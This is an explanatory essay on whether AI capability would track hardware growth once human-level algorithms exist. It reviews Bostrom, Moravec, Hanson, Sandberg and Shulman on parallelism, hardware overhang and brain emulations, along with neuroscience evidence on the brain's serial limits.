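# Would progress toward human-level AI track hardware growth once the software exists?

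## What the claim says

Human-level AI is AI that can do a person's cognitive work about as well as a person can. It needs algorithms that can do the work and computers powerful enough to run them, and forecasters have long disagreed about which will arrive last. The claim is about what happens if the algorithms arrive first. It says that the first human-level AI would have too little hardware to run well, and that its capability would then rise exponentially over time, as fast as people could add hardware. The argument is based on the structure of the brain, which does a huge number of fairly slow operations at the same time. A program built on similar lines could use more and more processors without needing any one of them to get faster.

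The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the claim in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He reasoned that AIs would keep getting smarter even if all work on software stopped, because upgrading to hardware twice as fast after 18 months would make them think twice as fast.

The claim applies only if the world is software-ready, meaning that people know the algorithms needed for human-level AI and lack only hardware, and computers still fall short of brain-scale computation. Brain-scale computation is the rate of computation thought sufficient to do what one human brain does in real time. That rate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The claim includes no date for human-level AI and no assurance that anyone will build it.

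"Hardware" should also be read as deployable hardware, meaning the computing power that people can buy, supply with electricity and use for AI at a given time. This can grow much faster than chips improve. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. Rising spending accounts for the difference. A forecast tied to "the growth of hardware" therefore implies at least two rates of progress, depending on whether budgets keep rising.

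### Exponential over time

The argument requires capability to rise in proportion to hardware, and hardware to grow exponentially over time. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, described the effective intelligence of an AI as proportional to the amount of fast hardware it gets. People sometimes loosely shorten the claim to "capability is exponential in hardware". Taken literally, that is stronger than the argument requires, because it would mean that each added machine multiplies capability by a fixed factor. If one extra machine doubled capability, ten extra machines would multiply it by 1,024.

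Proportionality is only one possible relation between capability (C) and hardware (H). Suppose that H doubles every d years, so that H = H₀ · 2^(t/d) after t years. Three simple relations between C and H lead to quite different futures.

If C = kH, where k is a constant, capability doubles whenever hardware does. This is the claim in its plain form.

If capability C = kH^a, where H is hardware and a is between 0 and 1, capability still grows exponentially when hardware does, but its doubling time is d/a, where d is the doubling time of hardware. With a = 0.5, doubling capability takes four times the hardware, so if hardware doubles every nine months, capability doubles every 18 months.

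If capability C depends on hardware H as C = k + b log H, each doubling of hardware adds the same amount to capability. Exponential growth in hardware then makes capability rise linearly over time.

Five years of nine-month doublings multiply hardware by about 100, and ten years by about 10,000. The three relations turn that growth into the following, with logarithms to base 10:

| Relation | Capability after 5 years | Capability after 10 years | Shape over time |
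|---|---|---|---|
| C = kH | 100 times the start | 10,000 times the start | exponential, doubling every 9 months |
| C = kH^a, a = 0.5 | 10 times the start | 100 times the start | exponential, doubling every 18 months |
| C = k + b log H | start plus 2b | start plus 4b | straight line |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the logarithmic relation in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This may be compatible with Sandberg's proportionality despite the apparent contradiction, because Sandberg counted extra copies and extra speed as effective intelligence, while Altman was writing about how intelligent a single model is.

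### Quantity, speed and quality

More hardware may allow more copies of a mind, a faster mind, or a mind that solves harder problems. These are gains in quantity, speed and quality. They correspond closely to the collective, speed and quality forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's later book, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes.

The number of copies that can run is proportional to computing power almost by definition, since twice the power runs twice as many copies. This doesn't determine how many copies can run at a given moment or what they achieve together. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that in late 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It based this estimate on a comparison between the text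 a model produces and the text or thought a person gets through in a working day. The same article also divided the hardware by an assumed 10^15 FLOP/s (floating-point arithmetic operations per second) per brain, and got only about 100,000. The two estimates imply different values of k, the constant of proportionality. Changing k moves the whole curve up or down but doesn't change the doubling time, so the claim about growth can hold even when the number of copies is very uncertain.

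A mind's speed is proportional to its hardware as long as extra processors can share its work. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of software emulations of human brains, or "ems", Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. That range depends on emulations being very parallel, because extra processors can't speed up a computation whose steps must each wait for the one before.

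The claim is weakest for quality, partly because quality has no natural unit. It is clear what it means to double the number of copies or their speed, but it isn't clear what "twice as clever" would mean. Researchers use indices instead. Epoch AI maintains one that combines results from many tests, and its best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. This fits the logarithmic relation, which predicts that scores rise linearly when computing power grows exponentially.

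It is still weak evidence for that relation. Software improved over the same years, so the index does not isolate the effect of hardware. The point scale is also a convention, and someone who defined capability as 2 raised to the power of the score divided by ten would see exponential growth in the same record. A claim that quality grows exponentially means little unless its author ties quality to something countable, such as the length of the tasks a system can finish.

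The claim that "capability will grow exponentially with hardware" is nearly trivial if capability means the number of copies, plausible within limits if it means speed, and undecided if it means quality of thought. Showing that more hardware can run more copies does not show that any copy will be a genius.

### A mind that runs too slowly

Suppose that someone finds the algorithms for a human-level mind, and that running it in real time takes 10^17 operations per second, which was Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain (his lower one was 10^14). Suppose also that the largest available machine performs 10^15. The program's answers are as good as a person's, but it runs 100 times slower than real time. It takes an hour and 40 minutes to do one minute of human thinking, and about 33 days of continuous running to do eight hours.

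*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, gives a formula for the number of years until hardware reaches the performance needed: T = log_R(H/C). H is the performance needed, C is current performance (not capability, as it was above), and R is the factor by which performance grows each year. Here H/C is 100, so performance must double about 6.6 times for the mind to reach human speed. That takes about five years if performance doubles every nine months, and about ten if it doubles every 18 months, the pace Bostrom used. If the budget is fixed and performance grows only through the present 1.7-year doubling in performance per dollar, it would take a little over 11 years.

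Parallelism matters to this calculation because it lets the owner close the gap by buying more machines. If the mind's work can be divided efficiently among 100 machines, they bring it to human speed at once, at 100 times the cost. Otherwise, the owner must wait for individual processors to become 100 times faster, and total chip sales are a poor guide to how long that will take.

Once the mind runs at human speed, the next doubling of hardware could run the same mind twice as fast or a second mind at the same speed. After five years at the nine-month doubling pace, the owner could run 100 minds at human speed, ten at ten times human speed, or one at 100 times human speed. Under strict proportionality, all three options need the same amount of hardware.

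AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. A second mind with its own memories also needs its own storage, so speeding up one mind takes less memory than adding another.

At present prices, the second mind costs less than the extra speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a faster version of the same model. Its *Fast mode* documentation describes up to 2.5 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, with no change in intelligence, at twice the standard price per token for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. An hour of continuous output in fast mode therefore costs up to five times as much as an hour at standard speed and yields 2.5 times the text. For the same money, a customer could run five standard copies side by side and get twice as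 much text as fast mode produces. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a markup of up to six times when the option first appeared, for an earlier model. Prices include profit margins and reflect what hurried customers will pay, so they are only a rough guide to hardware costs. Still, they are some reason to doubt that speed and quantity trade one for one on today's machines.

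Running one mind faster is more useful than running more minds at once. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. A fast mind can do the parts of a divided task one after another, but some tasks have to be done in sequence and can't be split among a crowd. Sandberg similarly doubted that 10,000 people doing research for one year could beat 1,000 people doing it for ten.

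For this reason some forecasters count copies and speed separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of 50 million people thinking at normal speed. This is a fair measure of how much thinking gets done, but it may be a poor measure of the results.

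### Which comes first

The slow mind in the example belongs to a hardware-limited world, where a lack of computing power holds back progress. In a software-limited world, there is enough computing power but the algorithms are missing. Many forecasts have assumed something like a software-limited world. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes a common argument that cheap brain-scale hardware will arrive first and the software will follow within two decades.

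Progress looks different if the hardware comes first. If the software arrives ten years later, with the same machine and the same nine-month doubling, the machine by then supplies about 10^19 operations per second. The program can run as 100 minds at human speed on its first day, without a period in which a slow mind gradually catches up. This is a hardware overhang, which means that when the software arrives, there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts it with the case where software comes first, in which the earliest powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare.

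After the jump, the number of minds can keep growing at the pace of hardware, as it would have without an overhang. The overhang changes the level from which growth starts, which may matter more than the growth rate to someone trying to prepare. Sandberg concluded that after an early arrival, growth would at first only follow Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, while a late arrival would be sudden.

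"Software first" may not pick out a single date, because hardware and software can partly substitute for each other. AI Impacts calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and notes that better hardware may make up for worse software. Grace (2015) described two extremes. At one, the brain's algorithms are easy, and human-level AI appears as soon as a project can afford enough computing power. At the other, the brain relies on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware could replace. Most possibilities lie in between. For example, people might know a crude program that needs 10^19 operations per second years before they find one that needs 10^17. During those years, the software would exist but progress would still be limited by hardware. Finding the better program would then let the same hardware run 100 times as many minds. *Computing Overhang*,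 an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses "overhang" in this second sense, for new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently.

### Four assumptions

The claim could fail in either direction, with progress slower than hardware growth or faster. It depends on four assumptions:

1. The brain's parallelism carries over to AI software. A parallel brain does not guarantee that a program with the same abilities is parallel too. If the program contains long chains of serial steps, more processors will buy copies and little speed.
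2. Capability rises in proportion to hardware. Under a power law with an exponent below 1, growth is exponential but slower, and under a logarithmic relation it is a straight line.
3. Software comes first. If hardware passes brain-scale computation before anyone has the algorithms, capability begins with a jump.
4. Software then stays fixed. If people, or the AI systems themselves, go on finding better algorithms, capability can outpace hardware, and the doubling time of chips no longer predicts the doubling time of anything else.

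## The argument as its authors made it

No single author stated the claim with all four assumptions. It grew out of short pieces written between 1998 and 2014, and several of their authors were mainly interested in something else, such as when human-level AI would arrive or the danger that one project would suddenly dominate the world.

### Progress at the pace of affordable computers

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as the machines available to AI researchers. He meant the machines researchers could afford, which were rarely the fastest in existence.

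Moravec's main evidence was historical. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), because laboratories cut their spending on each machine as fast as machines improved. In the 1960s they used computers that cost millions of dollars. By the mid-1980s a researcher had a $10,000 workstation of about the same power, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could match it. After that there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the power available to each program began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. He thought this explained why programs that read text and recognized speech appeared in the 1990s, after three decades of disappointment.

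He also gave a scale for computer vision. A program with 1 MIPS could track a white line, 10 MIPS could follow complex gray patches, 100 MIPS could follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. If each skill counts as one step, capability rose by one step for every tenfold increase in computing power, which is the logarithmic relation rather than the proportional one. But nothing in the record shows that following a road is one step beyond following a gray patch, rather than ten times as hard.

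Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina. Bostrom took his lower estimate from this calculation, so the two figures are not independent. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person. He expected machines with human-like performance to make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

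In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress. He pointed out that if the typical researcher's computer set the pace, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. He also objected to Moravec's examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. They worked instead on problems they thought required more knowledge, and Moravec's examples gave little evidence about those.

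Moravec replied with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers have ordinary computers whose power doubles every year and is enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers who each had a $10 million-a-year supercomputer would have enough power in year 14. He didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, and he conceded that with extreme amounts of computing power "other bottlenecks would come to the fore." Hanson answered that the model still needed a production function, a rule for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines.

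Without that rule, Moravec was assuming that software would keep up with hardware. He reasoned that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, and that engineers had already repeated much of that work. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, faster machines would not have determined the rate of progress. Even if Moravec was right, he was describing software that people rewrite for each new generation of machines, whereas the claim concerns software that is already finished.

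### Many moderately fast processors

In his paper, Bostrom argued from the brain's structure that builders would not need to wait for a very fast processor. Because brain-like computations are highly parallel, they could instead connect many moderately fast processors, either in one box or over a fast local network. He thought it might even become feasible to spread a large brain simulation over the internet. He assumed that the AI would be brain-like, which was reasonable for the route he favored, discovering the brain's learning rules and initial structure and reproducing them in an artificial neural network. The argument doesn't necessarily apply to a program built on other principles.

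When Bostrom wrote in the original paper that AIs would get smarter without new software, he was referring to processor speed. He called the result "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. He changed the measure in a postscript of August 2000, because IBM was planning a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors. He concluded that forecasters should read Moore's law as a statement about how much computing power a fixed sum buys after inflation. That amount had historically grown at the same pace as processor speed, but he warned that this might not continue.

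Once individual processors stop getting faster, it matters which measure the forecast uses. Suppose the computing power a given sum buys rises 100-fold in ten years. If that sum now buys one processor that is 100 times faster, every existing program runs 100 times faster, even one whose steps must run in sequence. If it buys 100 processors at the old speed, a program runs faster only if its work can be divided among them. Bostrom's original prediction, that an AI would think twice as fast on the next generation of hardware, depends entirely on parallelism in the second case but not at all in the first. The postscript therefore kept the exponential trend by making the growth claim assume parallelism.

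J. Storrs Hall drew a different conclusion from the same premise. In Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (short for "human equivalent processing power"), he accepted that extra processors would help little if intelligence were strongly serial, as Amdahl's law implies. He expected otherwise because the brain is enormously parallel, much of what it does is visual processing of the kind that graphics chips were designed for, and common AI methods such as search and statistics can also be divided among processors. Hall concluded that the hardware for AI was "basically here" and that people should get to work on the software, which means he saw software as the limit on progress. Parallelism lets every existing chip count toward brain-scale computation, so it makes a hardware shortage less likely as well as easier to end.

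Hall's reasons show that much of the work could be done in parallel, but not how efficiently a real machine would do it. Moravec had been disappointed by a parallel machine during a sabbatical in 1992, when he tried about half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He told Hanson that communication delays between the processors kept him from getting more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation delivered 20. The program was not strongly serial, but it had to line up two separate grids repeatedly, and the machine was slow at moving the data. This was one program on one early design, but it shows that work can be parallel in principle and still gain little from thousands of processors.

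Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, distinguished more carefully between serial and parallel hardware growth. Faster serial processing speeds up the whole mind, and even a small advantage adds up. A mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. But recent growth had been increasingly parallel, so a future computer with far more processing power than the brain might not think much faster. Sotala inferred from the brain's parallelism only that general intelligence must involve at least some highly parallel algorithms.

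Sotala suggested that extra parallel power might work like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in each decision. This fits an observation he took from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, while the serial part of the work stays about the same. The mind would think better, but little or no faster. As evidence, Sotala cited correlations between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. These make the idea plausible, but they don't show how much extra intelligence a doubling of parallel power would bring. They also compare brains that grew at different sizes, whereas a finished program might need new algorithms before it could use a larger working memory, and then the gain would no longer come from hardware alone.

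### The first emulation

Parallelism is easiest to defend for a brain emulation, because the program copies the brain's organization. Emulations were also the main example in a series of blog posts from late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The main disagreement, between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was over whether AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would leave everyone else behind. Three of the posts describe what would happen soon after the first emulation.

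In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups start brain-emulation projects once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, investment rises sharply, and the leader is probably not much more than a year ahead. At first the emulation is too expensive to sell, because its makers have copied the brain in as much detail as they can afford. They then look for ways to simplify it, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expected them to reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude easily, but thought further savings would soon become hard to find. They would start selling emulations once the cost, adjusted for speed, was substantially below the wages of some profession.

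The economist James Miller, considering an earlier stage, reasoned that the first success might come from an inefficient program on an enormous machine, because hardware can partly make up for worse software. A group with $300 million could use about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours by renting off-peak computers instead of buying its own. He guessed that the first emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking.

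His figures give an estimate of how long an emulation might exist before it matters economically. At that speed and price, hardware for one emulation at human speed would cost $30 billion. If emulations compete with human workers once the hardware for one costs a million dollars, the price has to fall 30,000-fold. That takes about 15 doublings of performance per dollar, or 22 years at 18 months each, which is the slow, predictable catch-up that the claim describes. But if Hanson's easy savings amount to a factor of 1,000, they would replace ten of the 15 doublings and shorten the wait to a little over seven years. Capability per dollar would then rise much faster than hardware alone would allow, during the period that the claim is about.

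Miller also expected people to react, because everyone would see that the cost was going to fall. Governments might devote trillions of dollars to the race, which would make deployable hardware grow faster than chips improve, at least while the money lasted.

Carl Shulman, who later wrote the 2010 paper with Sandberg, turned the question around and asked what happens if hardware stays fixed while emulated researchers improve the software. Shulman used three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

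ds/dt = h · e(s)

The number of researchers at work is h · e. A discovery that doubles e adds 1,000 researchers to a project whose hardware was running 1,000, and a million to a project that was running a million. The same software improvement adds more researchers when there is more hardware, and the extra researchers then look for the next improvement.

Shulman overstated his case when he wrote that steady doubling would need a different function e(s) for each value of h. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles steadily for any h, and h changes only the doubling time. With ten times the hardware, the doubling time is a tenth as long. His broader point still holds. A project that suddenly obtained much more hardware could start progressing much faster, and if discoveries became harder fast enough, a project with little hardware might improve only slowly.

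He thought such a jump was likely. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, computing hardware becomes the scarce input, and a government could give the project a large part of the nation's server farms. He expected this to allow many millions of copies at once, without any new chips.

Hanson replied that a lead in making emulations does not automatically bring a lead in making cheaper ones, since anyone else with wealth could invest in the same research. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could raise money on the capital markets. Both are objections to the idea that one project would pull away from the others. They give less support to the idea that software would stand still, and in Hanson's own scenario it improves by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could get such savings from an emulation without understanding it, and argued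 that anyone who could do so could also upgrade the emulated minds. The main participants disagreed about who would gain and how fast, but none expected the software to stay fixed.

### Which technology comes last

Whether the slow stage happens depends on which requirement for emulation is met last. Hanson's 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, listed three: plenty of fast parallel computers, a way to scan brains at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how each type of brain cell turns its inputs into outputs. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he had already guessed that, if trends continued, computers and scans would be fast and cheap enough in a few decades, but that good models of every relevant kind of cell part might well take longer. If so, hardware would keep getting cheaper while neuroscientists finished the models, and more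 computing power would be available than the first emulation needed.

The 2012 talk also relied on the assumption, which appears in *The Age of Em*, that an emulation's cost is proportional to its speed. Hanson called this assumption reasonable and did not argue for it there.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the order in which the requirements for brain emulation would be met as a matter of probability. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios had one date for sufficient hardware, one for scanning and one for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model, and emulation arrived on the latest of the three.

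To estimate when the hardware would be ready, the model first drew at random the level of detail an emulation needs, with draws centered on the detailed electrical behavior of neurons, and derived the required computing power from that. It then drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and found the year when that budget would buy enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. It projected computing power using S-shaped curves that Sandberg had fitted to historical data and that eventually level off. The model assumed that serious scanning research would begin at some point in the following 30 years and take about a decade, give or take a decade. Neuroscience would start at the same time, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

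Half of the successful scenarios had emulations by 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough. Sandberg repeated the exercise with another set of historical data, and again with purely exponential growth instead of the S-shaped curve.

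| Hardware assumption | Median arrival, if emulation arrives | What came last |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | generally hardware |

The exponential curve gives the latest date because it follows the long-run trend in computing, which was slower than the recent one. The choice of data also changes the answer to the main question, whether hardware is the last thing missing. Sandberg warned that the results were in many ways just the consequence of his own guesses, and the table supports this. He also keeps budgets between the same two limits for every date, although a richer future world could presumably spend more.

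The model is more useful for showing how the initial number of emulations depends on which technology arrives last. Sandberg calculated how many emulations a million dollars' worth of computing could run when emulation first became possible, since he thought emulations would begin to compete with people at roughly that price. When hardware comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford a single emulation on a budget of up to a billion dollars. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, the number is often in the hundreds and can run into the billions.

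In the hardware-limited cases, Sandberg expected plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animal brains would already work while human brains were still too expensive to emulate. In the neuroscience-limited cases, the breakthrough could come after a long period of little apparent progress. Energy might also be a constraint, since most scenarios needed far more power for an emulated brain than a biological one uses, and some needed more than the world's current electricity production.

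The model also leaves out Miller's slow emulation. Sandberg required real-time speed, and noted that a project could succeed earlier if it accepted a slower mind. If a mind running at a hundredth of human speed counted as success, hardware would be sufficient nearly seven doublings sooner. Hardware would then be the last requirement met in fewer scenarios, but more scenarios would begin with a slow mind that needed better hardware to run faster.

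### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg applied similar reasoning to AI in general, in response to the argument that human-level software would soon follow cheap hardware. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's summary of their talk, they spent much of it examining whether better hardware had improved AI. They found only a weak link in many fields. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They took this as a sign that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another, which put the serial bottleneck in the research rather than in the program.

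They did not claim to know how long the bottleneck would last. Their argument was conditional, and it considered two kinds of forecaster.

If software is the easier part, the first human-level AI should appear on about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. Sandberg assumed that effective intelligence is proportional to hardware, and added that more hardware makes for a bigger and faster intelligence explosion (the runaway process in which AIs build better AIs). With no hardware to spare, the explosion can proceed only as fast as people add more.

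Someone who thinks software is the harder part should expect a hardware overhang, in which more than enough hardware already exists when the software is finished. The intelligence explosion can then be abrupt, because nobody has to build more hardware before it begins. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently that human-level AI would arrive late and then develop smoothly.

Most of this reasoning is about how much hardware will exist when the software arrives, and it is persuasive on that point. The proportionality premise has much less support. Sandberg supported it only with a parenthetical remark that extra hardware might make an AI faster, give it greater intellectual power or let it exist in more copies. He did not argue separately for any of these effects.

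The claim that an early AI would have no hardware to spare is also open to doubt, for two reasons that other authors had already given. Shulman argued in 2008 that a project may reach its own hardware limit while using a small part of the world's computers. If it was using 1% of them and a government gave it the rest, its hardware would immediately grow 100-fold, as much as in five years of growth at the present nine-month doubling. The second reason comes from Moravec's account of training. He expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, and then copy the results. On those figures, a supercomputer that had just finished training the first human-level mind could immediately run 1,000 of them. A hardware overhang can therefore exist even when a lack of hardware delayed the AI. An emulation of an adult brain fits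 the early scenario better, since the brain has done its learning before anyone scans it.

Even if the software arrives late, progress need not be abrupt, because the first working program might be so inefficient that it uses all the hardware accumulated by then. The ratio of available hardware to the hardware that program needs is therefore what matters, and "early" and "late" are only rough proxies for it.

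Sandberg thought the abrupt case was more dangerous because society would have little time to prepare and the leading projects would be tempted to neglect safety. He considered slowing Moore's law but doubted anyone would want to. He also considered speeding up work on brain emulation so that it might arrive while hardware was still scarce, but noted that gaps in neuroscience could delay emulation too and lead to the same overhang.

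### Before human level

Bostrom's claim is about growth after human-level AI exists. People often apply the same reasoning to progress toward human-level AI, but this requires further premises.

The extension is simplest for Miller's slow emulation, which is below human level only because it's slow. The argument is the same except that it starts at a hundredth or a tenth of human speed instead of at full speed.

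Bostrom's argument about speed is harder to extend to a program that needs a certain amount of hardware before it can think like a person at all. A smaller version of that program would be less intelligent as well as slower, and predicting how its abilities would grow with its size requires a separate rule connecting hardware to quality. Among these early works, Moravec's scale for computer vision comes closest to such a rule, but it compares different programs. He noted that the best results at 1 MIPS came from carefully hand-written code, while at 100 MIPS the better programs learned from examples. His record therefore mixes the effects of larger machines with those of new methods.

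Learning also complicates the argument. Bostrom proposed that, given enough hardware and the right programming, machines could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and with objects. If such a machine ran at a hundredth of human speed and needed the equivalent of 20 years to grow up, its education would take 2,000 years on fixed hardware, and it would be too slow to hold a normal conversation with its teachers. If its hardware doubled in speed every nine months and it could always learn at full speed, it would finish in about eight years, with roughly half of the learning in the last nine months. By then it would be thinking more than 18 times as fast as a person. Nobody would have seen a slow adult mind gradually speed up, even though the learning algorithm was ready from the beginning.

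## What neuroscience shows about the brain's parallelism and computing power

Bostrom, Hall and Sotala all argued from the brain's parallelism. The evidence for it is good and comes from comparing how fast a neuron works with how fast a person can recognize something.

### At most a hundred steps

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, about a million times longer than an electronic component. Yet, as Feldman, Fanty and colleagues pointed out in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987), people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If each neural step takes 5 milliseconds, a 500-millisecond task allows at most 100 steps one after another.

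Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had introduced this limit in a 1982 paper on networks of simple neuron-like units. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, called it the "100-step program" constraint and used it to rule out theories of perception, memory and language that needed long sequences of operations. The AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for tasks like these. If recognizing a picture takes ten million elementary operations and must finish in 100 sequential steps, an average of 100,000 operations must happen at each step.

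Experiments on fast vision tighten the limit. *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images* describes several in which people looked for animals in photographs. In one, observers saw each picture for 20 milliseconds and were right about 92% of the time, with reaction times as short as 390 milliseconds. When observers only had to look toward whichever of two pictures contained an animal, they took 228 milliseconds on average, and the fastest reliable eye movements began after about 120 milliseconds. At five milliseconds a step, 120 milliseconds allows 24 steps, and preparing the eye movement uses some of those. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) reports simulations in which a single wave of signals passing forward through the visual system was enough for crude recognition. Becoming aware of the scene may take much longer and probably also needs signals that travel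 back.

The limit applies to the number of sequential steps, not the amount of work in each step, and only for tasks that people do quickly. An hour of thinking has room for 720,000 sequential five-millisecond steps, and the argument doesn't rule out a hard proof or a long plan using most of them.

The brain had to be parallel because its parts are slow. Electronic parts are fast enough for one processor to do the work of many neurons in turn, so that reason doesn't apply to AI programs. But people recognize pictures in fewer than 100 sequential steps, so there must be some way to recognize pictures without a long chain of steps. A machine using that method could divide the work among many processors, though engineers might find a different method first.

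The number of units that can work in parallel is also limited. More than a million cells carry signals out of each eye, so giving every pair of them its own unit would take about a trillion units, several times the number of neurons in the brain. Feldman and colleagues therefore ruled out any vision algorithm whose size grows with the square of the number of inputs. They also noted that a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while six connections was a lot for an output on a conventional chip. Moravec ran into this kind of limit with the Connection Machine, where his processors spent much of their time waiting for data.

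### One decision at a time

Psychologists have found that part of thinking seems to be serial. In the standard experiment, a person does two easy tasks in quick succession, such as pressing one key for a high tone and then another for a colored light. The second response is delayed, and this delay, called the psychological refractory period, is longer when the two signals are closer together. The first response is largely unaffected.

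The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and making the movement. According to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, perception and movement mostly run in parallel, while the choices happen one at a time. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100, so either task alone takes 400. If both signals arrive together, the brain has perceived both after 100 milliseconds, but the second choice can't begin until the first ends at 300, so the second response comes at 600. If the second signal arrives 200 milliseconds after the first, there is no delay and the second response again takes 400. Real delays are of this size, several hundred milliseconds according to *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*.

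Longer trains of thought are slow in the same way. *The Brain's Router* models how the brain links its parallel processors into a sequence, and puts each step at 100 to 500 milliseconds. That is two to ten steps a second, or at most 36,000 an hour. In this model the steps happen one after another, but each is long enough for 20 to 100 neural steps, and a great many neurons can work in parallel during each of those.

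A step of thought can use only a few items. George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind, and Nelson Cowan later proposed about four meaningful chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists spans that vary with the material, from around eight digits and nearly six concrete words down to one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when experimenters stopped people from silently rehearsing words, they consistently recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list.

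### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people produce or absorb when they do something as fast as they can. Their estimates count only differences that matter to the task, such as which keys a typist hits but not how hard. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and because English is predictable, each letter carries only about one bit (the information in one yes-or-no answer). That gives about ten bits per second.

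To test whether finger speed limited the typist, they looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits, and one record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. That is about 12 bits per second for perception and memory, close to the typist's rate. Rates for other activities range from about five bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects.

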